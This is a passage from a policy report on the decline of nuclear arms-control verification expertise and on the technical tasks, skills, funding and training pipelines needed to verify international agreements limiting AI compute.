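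The evaluation was honest, but it was a bad test for a training program. A student who started a doctorate on a 2015 grant would have been finishing it at the time of the evaluation, and no student could have kept relations between Russia and the United States from breaking down. The foundation had set itself a goal that only governments could reach. When governments moved away from that goal, funding for experts stopped just as relations were getting worse.

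Two other funders, the Pentagon's Minerva program and the Koch foundations, did not pay for physicists to work on treaties. Minerva, which started in 2008 and was worth $15 million to $20 million a year at first, paid for social science until the Trump administration ended it in 2025. The Koch foundations, whose founders opposed American military interventions abroad, spent about $25 million on university security centres between 2015 and 2019.

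### The end of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

The US government also closed the one agency whose whole job was arms control. Senator Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had long wanted to fold it into the State Department, and the Clinton administration agreed in 1997. The agency closed on 1 April 1999, and its staff and duties moved to the department. Its director had been able to advise the president directly, but after the merger the under secretary for arms control reported to the secretary of state and had to compete with officials responsible for other diplomatic concerns.

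It is hard to show how much expertise was lost as a result. James Timbie did some of his most important work after he moved to the State Department, but he was already experienced by then. The agency had hired scientists such as Zemach straight from research, and someone starting a career probably benefits more from a place where everyone works on treaties.

The State Department has since lost many experienced people. In May 2026 it finished firing nearly 250 foreign service officers, after cuts that also affected more than 1,000 civil servants, according to CNN (Hansler 2026, *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out*). The American Foreign Service Association estimates that about 2,000 foreign service officers left in 2025. A department spokesman called the idea that the department was being hollowed out "false" and said it now responds faster. Hansler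 does not say how many of those who left worked on arms control.

### Fewer places to learn the work

Many inspectors learned their trade by helping to write the treaties. *The Fading Pipeline*, a 2021 essay, describes how this worked at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which had also set up the Group of Scientific Experts. The essay's author represented the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency there during the negotiations on banning chemical weapons. In sessions of about six weeks, scientists, lawyers and diplomats from almost fifty countries argued over the text, then went home to revise their governments' positions. Junior members of the delegations learned what each country feared and how weapons programs operate. After they finished the chemical weapons treaty in the early 1990s, many of them moved to The Hague to set up the organisation that enforces it.

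Iraq was the other training ground. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. The inspectors had no model to follow and no training program. Specialists in all four fields planned the inspections together. Policy experts joined them on site, then went home to draft UN statements.

Both sources of expertise had dried up by 2021. The Conference on Disarmament had not negotiated a treaty for twenty years, and the UN inspections in Iraq had ended in 2007. International bodies often limited inspectors' contracts to seven years, so their experience was lost when they left. Nearly all the fellowships between an internship and a first job paid badly or nothing. According to the essay, the shortage was worst outside the United States and Europe, and foundations had moved their money to cyber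 security and artificial intelligence.

The essay relies on an experienced practitioner's judgement, not a survey or a count of inspectors, and its author admits that the damage is hard to quantify. It also covers chemical and biological inspectors, whose problems may differ from those of physicists. Its account of how people learned is more convincing than its claim about how few remain, because it explains why fellowships, which let people study the chemical weapons negotiations but not take part in them, would not be enough even with more money.

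### Retirements and the Stimson Center's study

McAllister's study for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, gives numbers for a related workforce. She reviewed government reports and academic studies between September 2024 and March 2026, held an online discussion with 12 specialists, and interviewed 17 people, some of whom had also joined the discussion. A government shutdown prevented some invitees from attending. The NNSA, which employs or supervises much of this workforce, paid for the study.

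About 62,000 people work for the NNSA and the laboratories, plants and sites it oversees. Around 18% of them, about 11,000, could retire now, and more than half have spent less than five years at their site. The median length of service fell from 12 years to eight over the past five to ten years. Many parts of the nuclear weapons workforce have many people near retirement, many beginners and too few in between, a pattern specialists call an "age bathtub". The NNSA is also short of federal staff. A 2020 agency study found that it would need 2,369 people by 2026, but its budget request for that year covered 2,003, about 15% fewer.

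In exit surveys, people said they left because of retirement at the plants, slow promotion nearly everywhere, and pay at laboratories in expensive areas. Participants in the discussion also said that younger staff were less satisfied with informal mentoring and on-the-job learning and wanted formal courses and a clear career path. These preferences are a problem for the apprenticeship model that Princeton used. The laboratories also had trouble offering even informal training, because project sponsors were reluctant to pay for staff who were not already experts in the work.

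The study is about nuclear security, meaning the protection of weapons, material and power plants. Many of the people it covers are guards, and it doesn't count treaty specialists. Its retirement figures are still relevant to verification because negotiators borrow experts from the same laboratories. The missing age group includes the mid-career physicists who would once have taken over from someone like Timbie.

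### New START after February 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, but its inspections had ended years earlier. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) notes that each side could make up to 18 inspections a year until the pandemic halted them in 2020. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then made them harder to restart. An American inspector who joined after March 2020 therefore never inspected a Russian base under the treaty.

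Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a time after it expired. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. On the day the treaty lapsed, President Trump wrote that American nuclear experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *After New START*). *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, lists the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to an extension. More technical experts would not have saved the treaty, because neither obstacle was a shortage of them.

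By September there were still no talks. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have started "yesterday", because a replacement would require long negotiations between experts (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China and the United States had last held arms-control talks in November 2023.

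*From declaration to feasibility*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, says that Russia and the United States still carry out several Cold War measures to prevent accidental war, including advance notice of missile launches. Its proposals for China start with the same kind of notice. It also suggests that China might voluntarily stay below New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely to exceed anyway.

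Two days before New START expired, Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated it, told the Senate that the United States should negotiate with Russia and China separately, and that the next agreement with Russia should limit all warheads. That limit would cover stored warheads, so verifying it would require the unused methods of the 1990s and 2010s, and someone would have to explain those methods to both delegations.

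### Attempts at renewal

Several organisations are trying to train that person. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran the first round of a fellowship called Future Arms Control Experts. Cortino was one of its 20 fellows, who included engineers, academics and foreign policy staff. Each group of four studied one negotiation: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the comprehensive test ban, the Moscow Treaty or New START. The group interviewed people who had taken part, wrote a short paper, and presented it alongside one of the negotiators.

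This is a good way to record what retiring negotiators know, especially about the Moscow Treaty, on which little has been written. The program's only visible results so far are 20 fellows and their case studies. Cortino's account appeared in November 2025, too soon to show whether any of the fellows will join a delegation. The program teaches more treaty history and diplomacy than physics, so it would suit a physicist who already knows how to measure a warhead.

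The Physicists Coalition for Nuclear Threat Reduction, which Princeton's program took the lead in setting up, involves far more people. Mian and von Hippel put its membership at nearly 1,000 in April 2023 and said it was helping to start similar groups abroad. Joining takes much less commitment than changing careers, so the figure is a better measure of physicists' concern than of their expertise. The coalition could still help recruit students.

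Governments have kept some practical work going. The State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American group, started a partnership in which countries with and without nuclear weapons rehearse the verification of disarmament. Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States run a smaller one. Exercises in both partnerships let young specialists practise with foreign colleagues before any treaty exists, much as the Group of Scientific Experts did with seismic data.

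## The tasks and skills in verifying AI agreements

No AI treaty exists to practise on, so people who study how to verify one start by imagining an agreement. Daley imagines one that would require the United States and China to declare any training run above a set amount of compute before starting it, and to have the run monitored. Both could still build AI as fast as they liked, but each would have warning of the other's largest projects. Daley thinks this is plausible only if neither country expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, because a country that was ahead and expected this would lose by warning its rival.

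### What a verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written mostly at RAND, break the problem into four parts. A verifier has to establish that:

- the declared runs happened as the developer described them
- the declared runs follow the rules
- the known clusters of chips are not doing other large jobs on the side
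- nobody has a large cluster that the verifier doesn't know about

"Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months. A cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole system is only about as good as that check. The second part is fairly easy in Daley's agreement because the main rule concerns the size of a run. The other three parts are hard.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four parts on its own. One uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate devices, one with taps on the network cables and the other with sensors such as power meters combined with recomputation checks. The last three depend on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. Several layers are used so that a cheat would have to get past all of them.

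### When a government and its companies cheat together

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) discusses a simple scheme in which developers report a large run in advance and the cloud company that rents out the chips checks the report before granting access. This could work against one dishonest company, but it would fail if the government had told the cloud company to lie.

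*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) treats the host government and all its companies as a single opponent. The working paper, published in June by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also assumes that the verifier's government and companies may be working together to steal the host's models and data. Under these assumptions, records from any one firm prove very little, and neither side can trust a complicated chip that the other supplied.

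The verifier's job is easier because a state that wants to stay in the agreement can't let its cheating be discovered even once. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, under which cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection times the loss from discovery exceeds the gain. If a state would lose ten times as much from discovery as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it.

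The rule works only if everyone agrees on what counts as discovery. A check may fail because of fraud, a software error or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. A host can disguise cheating as a glitch if it knows its rival forgives them, but treating every glitch as fraud would soon wreck the agreement. Seismologists faced the same problem with ambiguous tremors. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate them, but he leaves the investigation procedure for others to work out.

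### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites, so someone breaking an agreement may not need one conspicuous building. The supply chain for chips is also narrow. According to the UN board, one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

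Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left. They could also follow random samples of new chips from manufacture to destruction. They would need the skills of an auditor or a nuclear safeguards inspector, and enough knowledge of electronics to recognise a fake chip. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023.

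A chip could also report its location. Servers in several cities would send it a question, and the chip would sign its answer with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the device that sent it is no more than 1,000 km from the server. But a cheat who extracted the key could move the chip elsewhere and have another device answer from the declared address. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need better chip security than exists today.

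Cankaya's design does not deal with hidden clusters. In an online discussion, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a critic objected that the design fails if a government can build data centres the verifier doesn't know about. The reply was that this problem is very important but more political than technical. One paper can reasonably leave the problem to others, but IAEA inspectors left much the same gap in Iraq.

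Satellites can help detect data centres, since infrared images show their heat. People can also provide evidence, because it takes many of them to build, power and run a cluster of thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs and interviews the simplest layers of verification to set up, but they say nobody knows how well these would work against a state, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

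### Measuring power and network traffic

Large training runs use a lot of electricity for a long time, so a power meter can help detect them, but it can't show whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm. Programs that also analyse network traffic and memory use have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but those tests used ordinary jobs on cooperative systems. No one has systematically tested such programs against someone trying to fool them.

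Baker and colleagues suggest using the meters to check the host's accounts. An engineer calculates how long the declared work should take and how much power it should use. If a job that needs 60 days took 75, another job may have used the other 15. The host can reply that its software is slow. To judge that claim, the verifier needs someone who knows how fast a good team could have run the job, and few people outside the leading AI companies would know.

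Network taps collect more detailed evidence. In Cankaya's design, a splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the light passing through a cable, and either side can inspect the splitter with a microscope. A simple device then turns the copied data into hashes, which would expose any later change to the record. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the matching data. The host also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can check that only hashes are leaving. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes fitting such taps to every cable that carries information in or out of a cluster.

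Similar equipment is already on sale, and the Frankfurt stock exchange records its traffic with 60 commercial devices. But there is no version that two hostile governments have tried to break and still trust. One necessary part, a filter in fixed circuitry that removes hidden signals from the traffic, has only been built in a reprogrammable form. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors and to take weeks or months to install, but he has not measured either.

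Taps are also better suited to monitoring how companies serve users than how they train models. When a model answers questions, a few hundred chips can work as a closed group with modest traffic in and out. Training connects far more chips, so the verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the very fast links inside it. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler option for clusters that are supposed only to serve users. Each group of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The slow connections could carry text but not the huge updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this arrangement from the cabling without seeing any code.

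### Recomputing a random sample

Taps record the traffic in and out, but the verifier still has to check whether the declared work produced it. In a recomputation check, the verifier re-runs a random sample of declared work and compares the results. Cankaya would do this inside the host's own data centre, on at least three small sets of computers with no outside connection. The host, the verifier and a third party would each trust a different set. Nothing leaves the room unless all the sets agree, and what leaves is usually just confirmation that the sample passed. This is an information barrier, and Cankaya names the American warhead systems, including TRIS, as precedents.

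The results have to match closely, which is difficult because computers round off long sums, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers. The same model can give slightly different results on different machines, and a dishonest host could hide information in the differences. To prevent this, the host would record the type of chip, the software version, how it divided the work and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya reports that he has reproduced the rounding exactly for a small model. This work needs people who know both machine learning and numerical computing.

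Sampling makes the checks affordable. Suppose a fraction f of all work units break the rule and the verifier checks n units at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one violation is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of units break the rule, a verifier who checks 300 units has about a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, since the chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

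| Checks | Chance of a catch if 1% of units break the rule | If 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost certain | 95% |

The total number of units does not appear in the formula, so monitoring a million chips takes no more checks than monitoring a thousand. But in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 1% of the compute is the work of 2,000 chips, which over several months is roughly the amount Baker and colleagues call large. To catch a violation well below that size, a verifier would need thousands of checks.

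The formula is valid only under three conditions. First, the verifier must choose units at random after the host has fixed its records, or the host could clean up the chosen units in advance. Second, every check of a bad unit must expose it. If only half of such checks do, the chance of catching a bad unit with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Third, the verifier must sample from all the work the host did. Checking the records will not find a job run on a hidden cluster, which the records omit.

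The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If faults make 0.1% of honest units fail to match, an audit of 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time. A verifier who carried out an audit every day would have to explain a false alarm about twice a week.

### Erased memory, signed statements and sealed boxes

A recomputation check can confirm that a declared job ran, but it does not show what else was in the machine's memory. To rule out a hidden program, the verifier can have the host fill the memory with random data and then ask for random pieces of it at short notice. A host that kept a secret model in memory would not have room for all the random data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. A server reads its own memory in roughly 100 nanoseconds, but needs one or two microseconds to reach another server's memory and several microseconds to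 read a fast disk.

Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments, but as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. Someone who understands computer hardware and precise timing could work on this now.

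Attestation would make much of this unnecessary. The chip would sign a statement of which model it ran, on which data. Some AI chips already have such features, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used them in a trial of confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand an attack by a government. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable security features in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

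Rival states face a worse problem. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly changing its chemical composition, without altering the visible layout, so neither side could be sure of a chip the other had made. Cankaya therefore recommends having each side's equipment check the other's, instead of trying to build chips that both sides trust. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to become widespread, or five and a half to eight years in total.

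Seals and enclosures protect all the other equipment. Ansari argues that they should make tampering visible rather than impossible, which is also the IAEA's aim. Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious design, in which a guard processor sits beside the AI chip in a box that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Cankaya doubts that any seal will be enough against a state in the near future, so he also relies on cameras and guards. His enclosures would also have to limit data leaks by radio and through power lines. He thinks it is realistic to hold these leaks below a few thousand bits per second, but not to stop them completely.

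### What zero-knowledge proofs cost now

For AI, cryptographers can use the zero-knowledge proof in its original mathematical form, without the neutrons and bubble detectors that Princeton needed for warheads. The host would prove that a certain model produced a certain output without revealing the model, so nobody would need the guarded room with three sets of computers.

The proofs are still very slow. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one graphics chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens (pieces of words). By a rough count of the operations, the chip could have run the pass itself in well under a second, so the proof took more than a thousand times as long.

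Sampling helps here too. One chip can make about 108 such proofs a day, so a company that set aside ten of its 200,000 chips could make nearly 1,100. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.28% of that day's requests broke the rules. Extrapolating from smaller models, Cankaya estimates that a model a hundred times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance.

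These figures are for models answering users, but Daley's agreement covers training. The proofs also use whole numbers, and nobody has yet made them account for the rounding on real AI chips with a reasonable amount of computation. Cankaya keeps zero-knowledge proofs as his second choice in case they improve.

### Skills and readiness

| Task | Skills | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
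| Count chips and follow them from the factory | Auditing, inspection, statistics | IAEA accounting for uranium and plutonium | Possible now, with access |
| Find hidden clusters | Satellite imagery, energy data, interviewing | Searching for undeclared nuclear plants | Possible now, success uncertain |
| Measure power use | Electrical engineering, running large AI jobs | Neutron counts through a missile canister | Rough detection now |
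| Tap network cables | Optics, network engineering, circuit design | Seismic stations on the other side's territory | Commercial parts exist, no treaty version |
| Recompute a sample | Machine learning, numerical computing | Comparing a warhead with a template | Shown on small models |
| Prove that memory is empty | Computer hardware, precise timing | Measuring material left in pipes and valves | Early experiments |
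| Obtain signed statements from chips | Chip design, cryptography, hardware hacking | Authenticating an information barrier | Weak versions now, strong ones in 5 to 8 years |
| Detect tampering | Materials, mechanical design, breaking seals | IAEA seals and cameras | Seals now, but they also need guards |
| Prove results in zero knowledge | Cryptography | Princeton's warhead comparison | Small models only, no reliable date |

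Only the tasks in the first few rows resemble work that arms-control inspectors have done for decades. Most of the other tasks require engineers whom AI and chip companies also want to hire. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least developed.

Experts disagree widely on how long it would take to change this. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, using special hardware and one data centre that both sides had checked. Estimates for mechanisms built into hardware, collected for the UN board's brief, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The optimists and pessimists may partly be answering different questions, since it is much easier to build a device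 that catches a careless company than one that catches a superpower.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Unlike the warhead off Yalta, an AI chip emits only heat and radio noise, as any other computer does. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that any trained expert could check, but no such measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty that bans dangerous models, but it matters less for Daley's agreement, which counts computation, because computation needs chips and electricity.

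The same machines can also do both permitted and forbidden work. Daley cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with the fermenters of biotechnology. A silo has one use and stays in place, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is as conspicuous as a silo and as versatile as a fermenter. Enrichment plants can also make either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium, and the IAEA has inspected them for decades. But uranium leaves traces that inspectors can sample years later, whereas a chip can finish a forbidden job, load a permitted one and leave no trace except in the records.

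A government can decide how much of its own warhead design to risk, but the secrets at risk in an AI agreement would belong mostly to private companies. They include models, training methods and customer data, and some of the companies compete with firms in the verifier's country. Governments would have to force these companies to cooperate by law. Daley notes that AI laboratories, cloud companies and chip makers each have different secrets to protect.

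The threshold would also go out of date. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't change much from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that required a run exactly at the threshold when the treaty was signed would need only an eighth of that three years later, and nobody would have to declare it. Developers can also get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which involves no training run. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can hold forever. They think verification could monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do.

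*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear method won't work for AI. This is a better reason to study the history than to expect the same success with AI.

### Is the problem manageable?

Baker argued in 2023 that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than what nuclear inspectors had already done. He considered three obstacles: secrecy, cost and the lack of precedent. The superpowers had told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is surely more sensitive than the address of a data centre. He estimated that inspecting data centres would cost roughly what states already accept for nuclear safeguards, or less. Every strong nuclear verification system had grown out of a weaker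 one, so governments could begin with an incomplete system and strengthen it when they had the political will. He also found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, which is encouraging, though some violations may never have been discovered.

The weak point in Baker's case is secrecy. Nuclear inspectors succeeded largely because they never had to examine the secret itself. Recomputation checks would need something very like an information barrier, which no treaty has yet used, and it would have to handle far more complicated data thousands of times a day. Baker did make his conclusion conditional on someone developing inspection methods that protect secrets. He was also writing about mechanisms built into the chips, and in 2025 he and his colleagues described the security problems of those mechanisms as severe and unsolved. His case is therefore strong for inspections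 and chip counting, but still unproven for checking the work the chips do.

Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful. They say that current arms control is not ready for AI and that it may be too early for treaties, because countries are still working out what they want from the technology. In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals about military AI research without agreeing to limit it.

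Daley's objection would apply even if all the equipment worked. He argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Regular reports on a cluster might show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how often its chips break down. With better analysis, the rival could learn more from the same reports, including old ones. Fearing this, the host would supply less data, leaving more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the treaty at home, like the opponents of a test ban in Gallagher's history, would use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which would make the host more afraid of spying.

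The history of the test ban offers some evidence against Daley, since better seismology helped the United States to ask for fewer inspections. But seismograms revealed few secrets, whereas records from a data centre could reveal a great deal about its models. Whether Daley is right probably depends on whether engineers can separate evidence of compliance from other information, a property he calls "filterability". So far researchers have measured leaks of other information only in a few narrow tasks, and none of those tests involved a hostile state.

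Cankaya's design meets part of this objection, since the data stay with the host and the verifier receives mostly hashes. The verifier can also recheck old records with new software, so a cheat has to worry about methods that nobody has invented yet. But this is also what Daley fears, because an honest host can't know what future software might reveal from its records. The two sides could agree to destroy the records after a few years, but then a cheat would know how long it had to keep its secret.

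## What an equivalent training pipeline for AI would require

In 2026 the Institute for Progress, a research institute in Washington, estimated that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI, and called even that number optimistic. The count probably leaves out chip-security engineers and cryptographers who have the right skills but have never applied them to a treaty.

### People and money so far

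According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the field of AI verification began in 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called for using computer security, chip hardware and cryptography to check claims about AI. Cankaya and colleagues count three major studies of the field's open problems, published by MIRI, RAND and a group at Oxford in 2024 and 2025. Small firms, including Amodo and the start-up Lucid Computing, do some of the engineering.

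A newcomer has no obvious place to learn the whole subject. MATS, which pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers, and the Horizon Fellowship, which places technical people in Washington policy jobs, can each teach part of it. The CSIS fellowship for future arms-control experts covers treaties but not chips.

In 2024 three donors offered $4.1 million for hardware that could show rival parties whether AI chips were following agreed rules. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) gives the recommended grants:

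| Recipient | Amount | Main donor |
|---|---|---|
| Earendil (two projects) | $1,342,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Future of Life Institute |
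| Mila and the Center for AI Safety | $51,000 | Future of Life Institute |

About three-quarters of the money went to firms. The universities shared roughly $1 million, which would pay for two complete doctorates if a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year with overheads.

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered a further $2 million to $10 million in 2025. Longview, which advises donors, wanted tamper-proof enclosures, attacks on existing devices, workshops, and prototypes that could be in use within one to five years. It offered to help strong candidates find collaborators, but its five priorities did not include fellowships or degree courses.

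These two rounds total at most $14.1 million over two years, or about $7 million a year. Shared among 50 people, that is $141,000 each a year, which has to cover equipment as well as pay. Vela Uniform, the seismology program of the early 1960s, started with about $106 million in its first fiscal year, in 2024 prices, and was spending at a rate of about $700 million a year in its second. The AI grants' yearly total is about 7% of Vela's first-year funding and 1% of its second-year rate. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because Vela also paid for explosions and prototype stations, and chip companies spend money on security for their own reasons. Vela was also a government program from the beginning, while AI verification has relied mostly on private donors.

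### Government research programs

In June 2026 the US government announced AI Forge, a program that could change this. Granted AI (2026), a service for grant applicants, reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA set it up to fund university research on AI problems that matter to national security. They run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Each award is worth $750,000 to $3 million and lasts up to a year. A Department of War announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, gives the program's total funding as $40 million, enough for 13 to 53 awards.

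The topics named for AI Forge are understanding what happens inside AI models, keeping control of them and making them resistant to attack, but not compute verification. A one-year award is also poorly suited to training, because a doctoral student needs about five years of funding.

The Institute for Progress wants DARPA to start a separate program, modelled on Vela, to build complete working prototypes. It wants the NSF to pay for the underlying science, and notes that the agency has already set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs, independent organisations that take on problems too expensive for a single university laboratory. Compute verification fits that description well, but no X-Lab is required to choose it over the many other possible subjects.

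A research program also needs a target. The Berkner Panel gave Vela four ideas that its members thought were feasible. AI engineers don't yet have such a list. Amodo and Lucid say they need companies and governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check many rules and others only one. A device that shows a cluster is only answering users may not help show that a training run used approved data.

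### A consortium and its testbeds

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which more than 1,300 people signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them. The Institute for Progress objected that the signers did not justify their claims in detail, and that "pacing" could mean almost anything. It still recommended preparing verification now. Without verification, governments could limit AI only by crude means such as shutting down data centres, so an agreement to slow one dangerous activity might turn into a general pause.

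Its main proposal is an AI Verification Consortium, which CAISI would lead with the AI industry. The consortium would decide what to verify and by when, make grants, share out hardware, run prize competitions and brief diplomats. Private donors could set it up without the government, but the institute would rather have the government involved from the start, because rival companies may not cooperate closely otherwise and only officials know what an international agreement would need. The institute also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. It earlier proposed a CAISI staff of 184, most of whom would do work other than verification, such as testing models.

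The consortium's most urgent job would be to provide testbeds, since few researchers can afford the machines they need to practise on. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack over $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. The 2024 grants together would barely have bought one rack. The institute suggests that AI and cloud companies donate the hardware and that researchers be free to tamper with and break it, which no company would let them do to a cluster in use.

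Two smaller pilots are already running:

- Amodo is building a recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, with taps on the network cables. It is also working on power analysis, hashing of network traffic and ways to prove that a machine's memory is empty.
- Lucid has fitted verification equipment to racks of older H100 chips in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, meaning specialists who try to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

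Lucid's arrangement is better for training because newcomers can learn from the published failures. It also means the equipment is not judged by the people selling it. These accounts come from the firms themselves, however, and the main test will be whether the red team publishes findings that embarrass Lucid.

Prizes could draw in people who would never apply for a fellowship. In the ZPrize competitions, which did not involve AI, companies paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs of ordinary computations. Entrants made them 2.3 to 11.3 times faster on average, and up to 150 times faster in one category. Gains near the average would speed up proofs for AI models, which are much slower, but those proofs would still take a lot of computation.

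The institute also describes a harder contest. Each team would get a small cluster and sign mock agreements with the others about how to use it, for example to answer users but not to train models. Teams would win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. This resembles the practical training that nuclear inspectors got in Iraq, with less at stake. The institute admits that no contest can reproduce what a national intelligence service would try.

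Eventually the consortium would build a complete data centre that outsiders could verify. The institute gives no price for one, but cites RAND's estimates for a data centre secure enough to protect a model from foreign spies, which are $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a commercial one. The verifiable data centre would need a different design from the secure one, because every device that an inspector attaches gives a spy another way in.

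### Laboratories and universities

Surprisingly, the Institute for Progress proposes no verification project for the Energy Department's laboratories. Sandia, Los Alamos and others like them have spent decades building equipment that two hostile governments might both accept. They have guarded buildings, staff with security clearances, and people who know how to open a sealed box without leaving a mark. A laboratory could host a testbed and bring in students under two supervisors, as the Michigan consortium did. Repeating the consortium's five-year program would cost about $31 million in 2024 prices, though many of the students would probably leave too soon to become specialists.

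Fujimoto and Benz, two researchers at one of these laboratories, Pacific Northwest, have suggested a suitable first project. They suspect that the amount of compute behind an AI system predicts its dangers better for military AI than for AI in general. If further research confirms this, they argue, governments could build a system to monitor compute in military AI across several countries. Someone would have to test the idea on real military systems, which university researchers can rarely see. As with warheads, the drawback of using a weapons laboratory is that Chinese engineers and most foreign students could not work there.

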